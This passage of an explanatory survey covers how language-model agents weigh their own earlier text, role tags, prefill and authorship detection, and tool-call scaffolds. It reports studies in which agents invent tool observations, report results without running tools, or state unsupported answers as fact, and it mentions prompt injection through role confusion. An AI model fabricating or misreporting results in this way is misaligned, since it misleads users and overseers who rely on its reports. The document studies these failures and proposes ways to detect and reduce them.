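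Okcu and colleagues also took the beginning of the reasoning from one decision and inserted it after the prompt for another, where the model had originally made a different move. The model gave the move that went with the inserted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move 0.13 to 0.17. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its choice in only 5.8% of cases.

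A model can change its action without changing its beliefs, though. The researchers separately asked the model about nearby walls, the key and the door as its reasoning progressed. At 682 points where its preferred move changed, the correctness of these answers changed only 14 times. These changes of move were spontaneous, so they don't show what the inserted sentence did, but the sentence could likewise have changed the model's choice without giving it a false belief about the grid.

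### Trimming the history

If errors in the history cause more errors, one remedy is to remove them. Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the context of Gemma3-12B, and it kept the running sum correct for longer. Smaller windows worked better. The task is well suited to this because the model needs only the last total and the new word.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that models in ordinary conversations often need little of what they wrote before. Models do worse on school mathematics problems when the details arrive over several turns than when they get the whole problem at once, and deleting the models' earlier replies recovered part of the loss. In real chat logs, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often produced answers that GPT-5 rated at least as highly as answers based on the full history.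 Deleting the whole earlier conversation, including the user's messages, made answers much worse.

Huang and colleagues also used a language model to look for replies by GPT-5.2 that had wrongly carried something over from earlier ones, such as an invented fact or a setting from old code. It flagged 104 of 729 replies, or about 14%. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with irrelevant text of the same length, all 96 cases in the three most common categories disappeared. This shows that length alone doesn't produce these errors, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can't carry over an invented fact that is no longer there.

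An agent's history also records what the agent has done to the world. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when that record is wrong. The researchers stopped agents partway through planning tasks, just after the agent had stored a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from 319 such states, with four versions of the history. The stored value was wrong in every version.

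| History that the new model received | Share of the next unfinished or wrong entries it got right |
|---|---|
| The original, including the error | 50% |
| The original plus a note without useful content | 51% |
| The original plus a note that named the error and gave the correct value | 66% |
| A rewritten version in which the agent had stored the correct value | 44% |

Replacing an error in the history with the right value led to worse results than leaving the error in. The replacement also made the entry look finished, so the model had less reason to return to it. This explains only part of the loss, because most of it fell on other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that.

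A second experiment varied whether a message reported that a database change had succeeded and whether the change had actually happened. When the change had not happened, a false success message cut the task completion rate from 45% to 28%. When the change had happened, a true success message raised the rate from 38% to 49%.

These results fit the formula for intervening, which still includes an action's effects on the world. A program that trims an agent's history could safely delete a guess about a port number if the agent never used the guess. The program should keep a command that wrote the number to a file, because the file still contains the number.

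### Explanations for the error curves

Self-delusion would make errors lead to more errors, but so would at least two other mechanisms.

A model might simply imitate the pattern of its context. The Gemma3 models that stopped reasoning once the earlier reasoning was gone behaved this way, and imitation explains this without a false belief about the dictionary. But direct copying can't explain the planning experiment. If the model were only copying, the rewritten history should have helped, because it contains the correct value.

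A model might also infer that the author of the text is careless. Consider an ideal predictor that starts out thinking every error rate is equally likely. After k errors in n answers, it expects another error with probability

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

After 99 earlier answers, the predicted chance that the next one is wrong is about 1% if none were wrong and 26% if 25 were. This is a correct forecast for whoever wrote those answers. But a language model also uses its forecast to choose what to write, so a model that predicts an error is likely to write one. A person who noticed that a quarter of their sums were wrong would instead check the next one more carefully.

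Finally, a model might accept a false fact because it appears in its own output. In the running sum, believing a wrong total doesn't by itself lower the score, which depends only on the number added. But a wrong total also implies a wrong dictionary entry. If the history goes from 57 to −10 after "doubt", then "doubt" appears to be worth −67 instead of −64, and a model that believed this would be wrong again when the word came back. The word at turn 100 has appeared before in about 63% of runs. If such false beliefs caused the decline, errors would be more common on repeated words and would match the implied values, whereas carelessness would make errors equally common on new and repeated words.

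In the multiple-choice results in *Pigeonholing*, the models mostly repeated a particular mistake instead of making new ones. This suggests that they were copying the mistake or believed something false, rather than being careless, but the results don't show whether it was copying or belief.

### An experiment to separate them

The planning experiment is close to a direct test because it puts the same correct value either in a user's note or in the agent's own action. But Pakhomov and colleagues point out that the note was true and the rewritten action was false, so either the text's truth or its position could explain the difference. They also cite studies in which older models detected an error more often when it appeared as the user's than as their own.

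A cleaner test would use a hidden fact with a known correct probability. Suppose a program picks a server's port at random from four numbers, and the prompt explains this. The model has to guess and writes "The server listens on port 8080." The researcher then makes two copies of the transcript in which a tool outputs that sentence instead. In one copy, the prompt describes the tool as naming the right port 70% of the time and otherwise naming one of the other three at random. In the other, the tool always picks a number at random. The correct probability that the port is 8080 is 25% after the model's own guess, 70% after the informed tool's output, and 25% after the uninformed tool's.

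A researcher could ask the model to forecast whether a connection to port 8080 will succeed, once just before the sentence that states the port number and once just after. This would be a better test than asking for the port again, which would mostly show whether the model repeats itself. The researcher would also have to track the probability the model gave the number in each run, because averages over many runs would hide self-delusion.

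Carelessness and imitation are explanations that make different predictions. To test them, a researcher could put wrong sums into the context, either as the model's own output or as messages from a colleague, and then give the model new sums.

| | Forecast for port 8080 after the model's own guess | New sums after wrong sums in its own output | New sums after the same wrong sums in a colleague's messages |
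|---|---|---|---|
| Correct updating | 25% | No extra errors | No extra errors |
| Accepting a false fact | Above 25% | No extra errors | No extra errors |
| Inferring a careless author | 25% | More errors | No extra errors |
| Imitating a pattern | 25% | More errors | More errors |

A real model could show a mixture of these results. The guesses and wrong sums in the model's position should be ones it produced itself, because a model might treat text differently if it can tell that someone else inserted it.

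## Whether a model can tell its own text from text it was given

A model that could identify its own output could give its own guesses less weight and still learn from what users and tools supply. The scaffold records which tokens the model generated, but the model has to infer which text is its own from the role tags around a passage, the passage's position in the stream, its style, and traces of earlier computation that are available when it processes later tokens.

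### The transcript with its tags

Before a conversation reaches the model, software fills in a chat template, a fixed pattern that places role tags around each stretch of text. The table shows the port example from the first section in this form, with the tags described in words.

| Tag that opens the stretch | Text |
|---|---|
| System | You can run shell commands in the user's project folder. |
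| User | Which port does the server listen on? |
| Reasoning | The port is probably set in the server's config file. |
| Assistant, as a tool call | `cat config/server.toml` |
| Tool output | `port = 8080` |
| Assistant | The server listens on port 8080. |

Developers use these tags mainly to signal authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a convention in which a model should use tool output but never obey it, and should trust text under the reasoning tag and act on its conclusions. This rule is sensible for following instructions, but it makes it harder for a model to update correctly on its own guesses, because the model will trust them along with everything else under its own tag.

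Tags mark where text appears, which usually but not always shows who wrote it. A prefill appears under the assistant tag although someone other than the model wrote it. Conversely, if an agent guesses a port, writes it to a file and later prints the file, its guess comes back under the tool tag. The printed line accurately shows what the file contains, but it is no better evidence of the port the developers wanted than the original guess was.

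### Traces of earlier computation

As a transformer processes each token, it computes a list of numbers at every layer, called activations. When it processes later tokens, it can retrieve information from these activations through attention. The activations just before a token include the model's prediction of that token, so the model can later compare that prediction with the token that appeared.

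A model's activations depend only on the text so far. If someone inserts exactly the tokens that the model would have sampled, the activations are the same as if the model had written them, apart from rounding differences. The network therefore has no record of which tokens it wrote, and can only estimate how likely it was to write them.

For an ideal reader choosing between two possible authors, the odds are

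P(self | text) / P(other | text) = [P(self) / P(other)] × [p(text) / q(text)]

where p(text) is the probability that the model would write the text and q(text) is the probability that the other author would. In the two-box problem, the last factor is 1, because the expert and the uninformed imitator each open box 1 in half of all games. The same is true of any perfect imitator, because it samples from the average of what informed authors would write:

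p(a | h) = Σ_θ P(a | θ, h) · P(θ | h) = q(a | h)

If a model imitated experts perfectly, its guesses would read exactly like their statements, and the wording could not reveal who wrote the text. A later observation still could. Real assistants are not perfect imitators, and their style often differs from that of the people they learned from. This difference can help a model recognize a paragraph it wrote, but it is little help with a port number, which is too short to show much style.

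Software that deletes earlier reasoning makes the comparison harder. If an answer followed naturally from twenty lines of reasoning, even the model that wrote it may assign it a low probability once those lines are gone.

### Role probes

Ye and colleagues measured how tags and style affect a network's activations. They took ordinary web text, placed the same passages under each of five tags (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool output), and recorded the activations. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes

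P(role | activations) = softmax(W · activations + b)

For each role, the probe computes a weighted sum of the activations using learned weights, and softmax turns the five sums into probabilities. The passages were identical under every tag, so the probe could only learn the differences that the tags made.

The researchers then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening in the open model gpt-oss-20b. The table gives the average probability that the probe assigned to the reasoning role for the conversation's reasoning text.

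| Tags in the conversation | Probability of the reasoning role |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

With correct tags, the user's text scored 3% and the assistant's replies 5%, so the probe separated the roles well. But removing the tags or using false ones hardly changed the probe's result for the reasoning text. The style of that text was enough to produce the pattern that the reasoning tag produces in web text.

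A larger test used 200 real conversations and four open models. When the researchers put users' messages under tool tags, the probes still assigned the user role a probability of 76% to 88%, and the tool role never reached 20%. The probes also assigned text a lower probability of being system text the later it appeared, and inserting system tags did not change this. Plain statements about who was speaking also shifted the results.

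A linear probe can show that a pattern is present in the activations, but not that the network uses the pattern or has no other information about the source. The correct tag could be recorded in another combination of activations that this probe doesn't measure. A researcher could test this by training a second probe to recover the tag from conversations in which tags and styles vary independently. The first probe also divides all its probability among five roles, with no option for "none", so the 83% for untagged text does not mean that the model is 83% sure it wrote the passage.

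Ye and colleagues found that attacks exploiting the confusion succeeded more often when the probe showed more of it, which is evidence that the pattern affects behaviour. Researchers can test more directly whether a model uses such a pattern by changing its activations. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes earlier work on Llama-3-8B-Instruct that found a direction in the activations linked to authorship. Adjusting the activations along this direction made the model claim or deny that it had written a text.

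Style can sometimes show who wrote a text even when its tag is wrong. For example, if a scaffold puts a model's earlier reasoning under a user tag, the style still points to the model. But style can't distinguish a guess from a calculation if the same model wrote both in the same tone.

### Whether the model meant to say a word

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models check their output against earlier activations. He showed a model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models usually said, correctly, that it was an accident.

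A model could produce this answer from the text alone, because "bread" is an unlikely reply to the sentence. It could also use the activations that held its original prediction. To find out which, Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations linked to the word "bread" and added it to the model's activations while the model processed the sentence, before it reached the inserted reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then often described "bread" as intentional and made up a reason for having thought of it.

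Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for the inserted word made the model less likely to call the reply an accident. As a control, he added the pattern for a different word, to check that the result did not come from disturbing the network in general. Adding the right pattern after the reply, during the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its state before the word appeared. He also had the model copy out the sentence to check that the added pattern had not overwritten it.

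The effect appeared only in certain layers, peaked slightly past the middle of the network, and was clearest in Opus 4 and 4.1. Lindsey compared models using the best layer and strength for each, which favours large effects. He used few prompts, and this kind of interference never occurs in training. In a separate test, he asked models whether they noticed an added concept, and the two best detected and named it only about 20% of the time.

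*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports a related effect in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The researchers asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but inserted "Haggis is" as the start of its answer. They then asked it whether someone had inserted the opening. Across five such topics, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the stored activations for the question with those from a request to describe haggis, the probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The swap worked even when they made it after the model had finished its answer, just before its verdict.

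They interpret the stored activations as holding the model's intention. A simpler explanation also fits. The swap replaced the model's whole representation of the question, so the model may have effectively seen a request to describe haggis. "Haggis is" would then be an obvious way to begin, and the model would not need to remember any intention to say it.

Both experiments inserted text that the model was unlikely to write at that point. If someone inserted "8080" where the model gave equal probability to that port and three others, the comparison would have little to detect.

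### Detecting inserted text without changing the network

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used ordinary prompts to test whether models can detect text they didn't write. They collected everyday choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, and kept those on which a model gave the same answer to seven rewordings of the question. They then inserted text arguing for one side into the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply. Afterwards they asked the model whether it had written all the earlier text presented as its own, and made it answer without reasoning.

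Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of insertions that went against its preference, depending on their position, and never flagged its own text as inserted. With a more helpful prompt, it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning. So the model had much more information about authorship than its immediate answers showed. Four of the eight models in the main comparison detected insertions at rates above chance.

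The models seemed to rely on more than one sign of authorship. When another model reworded the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often, which suggests they were using style. In longer coding transcripts, some models were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. Opus 4.5 also responded to hidden formatting marks that the testing software had accidentally added to another model's messages, and removing the marks changed its answers. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything in the coding transcripts, including most of its own successful runs.

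Wang and colleagues replaced a turn in existing conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever commented without prompting that a turn was not theirs, and they did so rarely. When asked directly, Opus 4.6 told original turns from replaced ones fairly well, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. An agent working on a task is not asked this question, so it may make little use of this ability.

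### Recognising one's own style

Other studies give a model a finished text and ask whether the model wrote it. Their results conflict. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most of the ten models tested scored below 90% on this question. A model that always answered "no" would score 90% if each of the ten had written a tenth of the texts. When asked which of the ten had written a text, the models did little better than chance.

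St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) show in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* that the format of the test explains much of the disagreement. Models did better when they compared two texts than when they judged one, and better when the texts appeared in a user's message than under the assistant tag. The hardest combination, a single text under the assistant tag, is also the closest to an agent reading its own history. In that format, all twelve models had an estimated accuracy within five percentage points of chance when the other possible author was an equally strong model.

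Models also tended to claim as their own whichever text they considered better. When comparing two texts, a model's quality judgments accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in its authorship judgments, depending on the kind of task. When the other text came from a stronger model, accuracy could fall below chance. Quality is an unreliable cue for an agent, which could mistake an expert's well-written file for its own work or attribute its own clumsy guess to someone else.

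Asvin G. and Lindsey found a sign of recognition that can be measured without asking the model. They measured the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities while it read five models' answers to the same 20 questions. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms) in models with about 70 billion.

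OLMo-3's developers published versions of the model from several stages of training, and the gap was absent after pretraining. This fits the argument that perfect imitators have nothing distinctive to recognise. Fine-tuning on example answers produced a gap only under the assistant tag, so the gap can appear without training on the model's own output. Further training on preferences between answers extended the gap to text under user tags and text with no tags, and reinforcement learning made it larger. The experiments used simple prompts and did not include agents whose histories mix their own text with tool output.

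### The efference copy and marked embeddings

Animals have a related problem, because their own movements change what they sense. Ortega and colleagues point out that when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the sensory system. This efference copy lets the sensory system avoid mistaking the animal's own actions for outside events. One hypothesis is that this is why people can't tickle themselves.

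The brain produces an efference copy of a motor command when it issues the command, so it does not have to work out afterwards whether a movement looked like one of its own. The nearest equivalent for a language model is the scaffold's record of the text it sampled from the model, which has to reach the model through its input.

Role tags carry this information at the start and end of a passage. Engineers can also mark every token. A standard model represents each token at first by an embedding, a fixed list of numbers that is the same whoever wrote the token. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, change the embedding according to the token's role. Their method leaves instruction tokens as they are and rotates the embeddings of data tokens by taking the numbers in pairs:

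(x, y) → (−y, x)

The model can still recover the word's meaning because the rotation is the same for every data token. The rotation adds no parameters, so engineers can build it into an existing model and then fine-tune the model to use it.

The researchers tested the method by placing an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scored well if it followed the instruction in the first case and ignored it in the second. Across six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, rotation raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over comparison models that had only special tokens around each part and a prompt explaining which was which. An earlier method, ISE, which adds a learned vector to each data token's embedding instead of rotating it, did not consistently improve on tags.

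Zverev and colleagues marked data, not the model's own output, and measured which instructions a model followed, not what it inferred. But they note that further rotations could mark more roles, and one rotation could mark tokens sampled from the model. This would be a practical way to give a token x and its intervened version do(x) different symbols, as Ortega and colleagues recommend. Su and colleagues' parallel streams would also do this.

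A mark helps only if developers apply it correctly during training. When they fine-tune a model on expert transcripts, the expert's actions normally appear under the assistant tag. If those tokens also carried the mark for the model's own output, the model would learn that marked text comes from someone who knows the answer, and even a perfectly reliable mark would then strengthen self-delusion.

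### Recognition without the right update

Current models therefore have some information about authorship, but it is unreliable and mixed up with style, quality and accidents of formatting. Tags are the most accurate source in an ordinary run, yet the probe results suggest that style can outweigh them. The cost of this uncertainty depends on how different the possible authors are. In the port test proposed in the previous section, suppose the sentence naming port 8080 could be either the model's own guess (right 25% of the time) or the informed tool's output (right 70% of the time). If the model is 90% sure that it wrote the sentence, its belief in port 8080 should be

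0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 70% = 29.5%

If it thinks the two authors equally likely, its belief should be 47.5%.

A model can correctly identify who wrote a passage and still update its position wrongly. Wang and colleagues separately recorded whether Opus 4.5 flagged an insertion and whether it abandoned the position the insertion argued for, and found that it often did one without the other.

| Place of the insertion | Flagged it but kept its position | Did not flag it but abandoned its position |
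|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 4% | 28% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |

The models in this test could return to a stable preference without identifying who wrote the text. A model that has guessed a hidden fact, such as a port number, has no such preference and has to return to the uncertainty it had before the guess.

Recognising its own text can also make a model more confident, when the correct response to a guess is to stay uncertain. Asvin G. and Lindsey added single tokens to fixed contexts and found that the change in entropy roughly followed

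ΔH / H ≈ α · (S − H) / H + β

where H is the entropy before the token and S is the token's surprise, the negative logarithm of its probability. When the model picks one of four equally likely ports, S equals H and the first term is zero. But β was strongly negative in the chat format, so entropy tended to fall even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. This measures confidence about the next token, not belief about the server, and a model can reasonably be sure how its sentence will continue. It does show that the networks react to their own text by becoming more certain of something.

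Training models to recognise their own text had a similar side effect. After St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three models to do this, the rate at which the models judged their own text to be the better of two rose by a median of 25 percentage points. The training had rewarded only correct claims of authorship, so it did not teach the models to treat their own text with more caution.

The network may still contain the information needed for the right update. The activations just before a guess reflect how uncertain the model was, and later tokens can attend to them. If a model learned to use these activations whenever it read one of its own guesses, it could recover its earlier probability of 25% for each port, even though the text now contains a confident sentence about port 8080.

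## How software around the model turns text into actions

ReAct, a prompting method from 2022, popularized the loop in which a model writes a thought and then a command, and a scaffold runs the command and returns the result as an observation. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* treats this loop as the archetype of a tool-using agent.

### One tool call from start to finish

OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models on a format called harmony and documents the text at each step. The table follows OpenAI's example of a weather tool, with the special tokens left out.

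| Step | Who writes it | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description (shortened) | The scaffold's developer | `type get_current_weather = (_: {location: string}) => any;` |
| Question | The user | What is the weather like in SF? |
| Reasoning | The model | Need to use function get_current_weather. |
| Recipient | The model | `to=functions.get_current_weather` |
| Arguments | The model | `{"location":"San Francisco"}` |
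| Result | The tool; the scaffold copies it in | `{"sunny": true, "temperature": 20}` |

The scaffold ends its prompt with the opening of an assistant message, and the model writes the rest, including the remainder of the header. The header names a channel and, for a tool call, the recipient. Reasoning, tool calls and answers to the user normally go in different channels.

After the arguments, the model produces a special stop token that signals a tool call, and the software that runs the model stops sampling. A parser splits the text into the tool's name and its arguments, and the scaffold runs the function with that name. The scaffold puts the result in a new message labelled with the function's name and prompts the model to continue. The new request contains everything in the table, including the reasoning. OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes the same arrangement for the company's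 commercial interface.

Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent* builds a working agent of this kind in under 350 lines of code. Its thermometer tool always returns 25. The model has no information about how the tool works, so it tells the user that the current temperature is 25°C. The scaffold can guarantee that a program wrote the observation, but not that the program measured anything.

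### Malformed calls

A model can reach its length limit partway through a call's arguments, leaving `{"location":"San Fran`. The harmony parser in vllm-mlx looks for the token that should close a call. If the text ends without that token, the parser treats the arguments as truncated and does not make a call from them.

A call can also be complete but wrong. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) describes agents that wrote `duration` where a calendar tool expected `duration_minutes`. The text is well formed, but the tool's own check rejects it, and the error message goes into the stream as an observation. The model can then correct the name and try again. Gurram's prompt showed a placeholder instead of the tools' parameter names, and some calls copied the placeholder's key, `param`. In 79 of 175 runs, GPT-4o-mini made at least one call that failed the check.

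Developers can prevent formatting errors during sampling. At each step, the software rules out every token that would break the required format, and the model samples from the rest. OpenAI notes that describing a format in the prompt influences a gpt-oss model but does not guarantee that it will comply, so developers have to enforce the format themselves. XGrammar, a tool for this purpose, can also limit the model to one call and end generation when that call closes.

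A correctly formatted call can still contain a guess, because the model may fill a required field with a value the user never gave. The thermometer in Educated Guesswork's agent requires a room name. When a user asked for the temperature without naming a room, the model often filled in "living room", though it sometimes asked which room the user meant. Strict enforcement of the format makes such guesses more likely once the call has begun, because the model can no longer leave the field out.

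### When the model writes the observation

If the software doesn't stop generation after the call, the model keeps predicting text. It may write `Action: get_weather {"city": "London"}`, then `Observation: 14°C and cloudy`, and then an answer based on that. This is a good prediction of the transcript, because results follow calls in such text. But the model sampled the observation itself, so those tokens are action tokens and contain no information about the actual weather in London. In the training text, a line in that position usually came from a program that had looked up the answer, so a model that conditions on it as usual will treat the invented weather as a real result.

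Gurram measured how often agents report tool results without running any tool. He tested 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. His scaffold set no stop sequence. If a model wrote both an action and a final answer in one response, the scaffold's parser accepted the answer, and the action never ran.

Invented results appeared in 0% of runs for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B and in up to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are lower bounds, because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model judge found. Among the commercial models, 469 runs contained no tool call, and in 462 of those the model had written an action and an answer together. The scaffold is therefore partly at fault. Qwen2.5-14B ran tools in 61% of its runs with that scaffold, but in 93.5% with an interface built for tool calls.

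People who read only an agent's answers may not notice that it invented a result. Three annotators judged a sample of runs against short descriptions of the tasks. In eight of the 18 cases where their majority verdict differed from a check of the recorded tool calls, the agent had described a plausible result without running anything. Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% on a simple text-matching measure but 5.6% on the check of its tool calls and values.

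### When a real tool returns bad data

A stop token prevents the model from inventing an observation, but the agent can still draw a false conclusion from a real one. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and made tools fail at chosen points. The table shows results for four of the nine kinds of failure, averaged over the agents.

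| What went wrong | Correct answer | Wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact | Agent reported failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool returned partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| The tool returned corrupted output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| The system denied permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| The database was locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Kaynar and colleagues call every answer in the third column a fabrication, but the word covers different mistakes. In one run, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The tool had returned only half the rows, and the agent added those up correctly but treated them as the whole table. The answers given after a denied permission look more like invention, since the agent got no data from the refused read, though it could also have misread something it found elsewhere.

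When a tool returned partial or corrupted data, the agents usually accepted it. In 91% of these runs, they repeated the faulty call at most once. All four agents gave false answers most often after partial data, including DeepSeek-V4, which gave false answers in only 5.5% of its runs overall. When the researchers removed the agents' written reasoning, the rate of false answers rose by 8.3 percentage points.

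The scaffold can check an answer against its records. Kaynar and colleagues wrote code that extracts the main values from a final answer and sends the answer back for revision if none of them appears in any tool output. The code also recomputes totals and averages from the retrieved rows. These checks, together with a stronger language model that supervised each step after an error, raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut the share of false ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. The figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the code contributed.

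Such checks need careful design. Gurram tried a simpler one that withheld any answer containing a number that appeared in no observation. It withheld 62 of GPT-4o-mini's answers, but without the check, the model got only 24% of those tasks wrong, which is below its overall error rate. The check had wrongly flagged list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported values.

Even a good check of this kind will accept a value that the agent guessed, wrote to a file and later printed, because the value then appears in a tool output. To catch this, the scaffold would have to trace the value back to the agent's own command.

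### What the interface settles and what it leaves alone

An explicit interface settles three questions that plain text leaves open. First, only text in the call format has effects outside the conversation, so a model can discuss a command to delete a file without deleting it. Second, if the model's generation stops when it should, the scaffold or a tool writes all text labeled as coming from a tool. Third, the scaffold decides which calls to allow, whatever the model writes.

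The interface doesn't change how the model updates on its own call. In a hypothetical example, a user asks whether a server is running. The agent has a tool that tests a single port, and the agent must supply the port number. The server is running with probability 0.9 and, independently, uses one of four equally likely ports. The agent guesses 8080, the scaffold runs the test correctly, and the tool reports that nothing answered.

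The server may be down, or the agent may have tried the wrong port. If the agent treats its choice as a guess, the probability that the server is down is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.75) = 13%

Now suppose that in the training text, people who ran this test named the right port 97% of the time. An agent that counts its own call as such a person's would calculate

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.03) = 79%

and would probably tell the user that the server is down. The call was valid and the observation was true. The error comes from the number that the agent put into the call, which stays in the context as ordinary tokens.

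The call in the context is also an imperfect record of what the tool did. In a second experiment, after the model wrote the agent's first call but before the tool ran, Gurram's software changed one argument, for example from London to Manchester. The agent then received the result for Manchester. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate was 52.4% without the change and 74.5% with it. In the pairs where the changed run made at least one call and no call failed the tool's check, the rates were 26.3% and 71.0%.

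The change turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 286 pairs. In 157 of these, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument, and in 152 of those 157 the call it wrote had been correct. These agents apparently assumed the observation was about what they had requested. That is normally reasonable, since scaffolds rarely alter calls, but only the scaffold's records show which call ran.

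A model can also give its own call too little weight. Educated Guesswork's agent had a tool for turning on the heating, but the tool controlled no heater. When a call to it returned an empty result, the model, Mistral Small, wrote that it had no access to external tools, although its context contained two calls it had just made. When the tool returned "The heat is now on" instead, the model replied that it had turned on the heat.

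### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* gives a general account of the boundary between model and scaffold. The name refers to Descartes' division between mind and body, but the paper makes no claim about minds. It is about control, meaning which part of a system decides when to stop, when to retry, what to remember and what to permit. In these agents, the scaffold handles much of this control.

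The paper contrasts this with animal brains, which evolved to control behaviour. Prediction developed in them because it improved control, and signals pass constantly between the parts that predict and the parts that move muscles or store memories. Developers of language model agents instead train a predictor first and then build control around it.

According to the paper, separating the model from the software that carries out its actions has several benefits. The model starts with skills learned from human text, which already contains solutions and corrections that people found by acting. Engineers can replace a tool without retraining the model. They can also log every call, run code in a closed environment and limit what the agent may do.

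The main drawback of acting through text is that the model can affect the world only through a narrow format that the scaffold can parse. The scaffold doesn't receive anything the format leaves out, such as how sure the model is. The model's behaviour can also depend on details of the format that are irrelevant to the task. A model may therefore look less capable than it is until someone makes a small change to the scaffold, so the effects of such changes are hard to predict. A model trained mostly on records of other people's actions may also judge poorly what its own actions will achieve.

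The paper supports these claims with earlier research and reports no measurements of its own. Gurram found that Qwen2.5-14B ran tools far more often with a different interface, which is direct evidence that an agent's behavior depends on its scaffold. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) provides more evidence, from agents that ran a chemistry simulator and answered 158 multiple-choice questions. The simulator's reports can exceed 800,000 characters. In one condition, the scaffold pasted the whole report into the context, and in the other, it gave the agent a table of contents and the agent chose which lines to read. The agents' simulations produced the correct value about as often in both conditions, but the agents gave that value as their answer less often with the table of contents.

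The paper describes two ways to move away from today's mixture of learned and engineered control. Developers can leave the decision to act with people and use models only for services such as planning and checking, or they can train a model to handle more of its own memory, retries and stopping. In the first case, a person who follows the model's advice still has to know which parts are guesses. In the second, the model might learn better judgement from the results of its actions, but it would still read its earlier actions as text unless its design changed too. The paper predicts a gradual move towards the second option, because reinforcement learning lets a model learn to do the control work that scaffolds used to do. Engineers would then have fewer places to check the agent from outside.

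### Actions outside the vocabulary

Some designs change the model itself. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) adds actions that are not words. The model starts in a language mode, where it writes ordinary tokens. At any point it can choose a routing action that switches it to an outside environment, such as a calculator. It can then choose only that environment's actions, and the environment responds to each one until the model returns to language mode.

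This design changes the first part of the definition of having no separate action channel, that actions and observations share one vocabulary. The scaffold no longer needs a parser to find calls in the text, and the model can't trigger a tool by mentioning it. While the model is in an outside environment, it has no ordinary tokens, so it can't write the observation itself. Once it returns to language mode, it could still write a sentence that looks like a result.

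The second part, that past actions return as context, stays the same. After each action, the program appends a text description of the action to the history, followed by the observation:

new history = old history + description of the action + observation

The history could therefore contain the same words whether a model chose the calculator or merely wrote the same description. The third part, that one network predicts both actions and observations, also stays mostly the same, because the network that chooses the new actions can still assign probabilities to any text.

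During training, the researchers also force the model to switch to an environment at plausible points where it had originally continued in language, and they use these attempts alongside the originals. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* reports that the trained model outperformed strong baselines that acted through ordinary tokens, and that it learned to sort four items with perfect accuracy when it could see only part of the problem. The forced switches intervene on the model's choices and give it experience of actions it would rarely choose. But they are meant to improve exploration, and better results on these tasks don't show how the model updates on its own choices.

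Another possible design separates the choice of an action from its wording. One network picks a code, called a latent action, from a small learned set, and another writes text that fits the code. This changes the first part, because the codes are not words, and may change the third, because different networks can choose and write. The second part remains if the text goes back into the context. The original problem could also recur in the codes. If training assigns a code to each passage of human text by looking at what the writer did next, the code reflects what the writer knew, and the network that turns codes into text learns to rely on that. A code that the model picks for itself doesn't contain the writer's knowledge.

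### Parallel input and output streams

When a user and a model share a single stream, one side always writes first. They can't play a fair game of rock, paper, scissors, because whoever writes second has already seen the other's choice. Speech models have a practical reason to avoid this restriction, because people talk over each other. Su and colleagues cite Moshi, a 2024 speech model that receives the user's speech and its own speech as overlapping streams. At each time step, Moshi adds together the numerical representations from all its streams to form one input.

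Su and colleagues apply the idea to text. At every step, their model produces one token, which may be empty, for each output stream. The probability of all the streams together is

p(all streams) = ∏ₕ ∏ₜ p(yₜ⁽ʰ⁾ | all tokens in every stream before step t)

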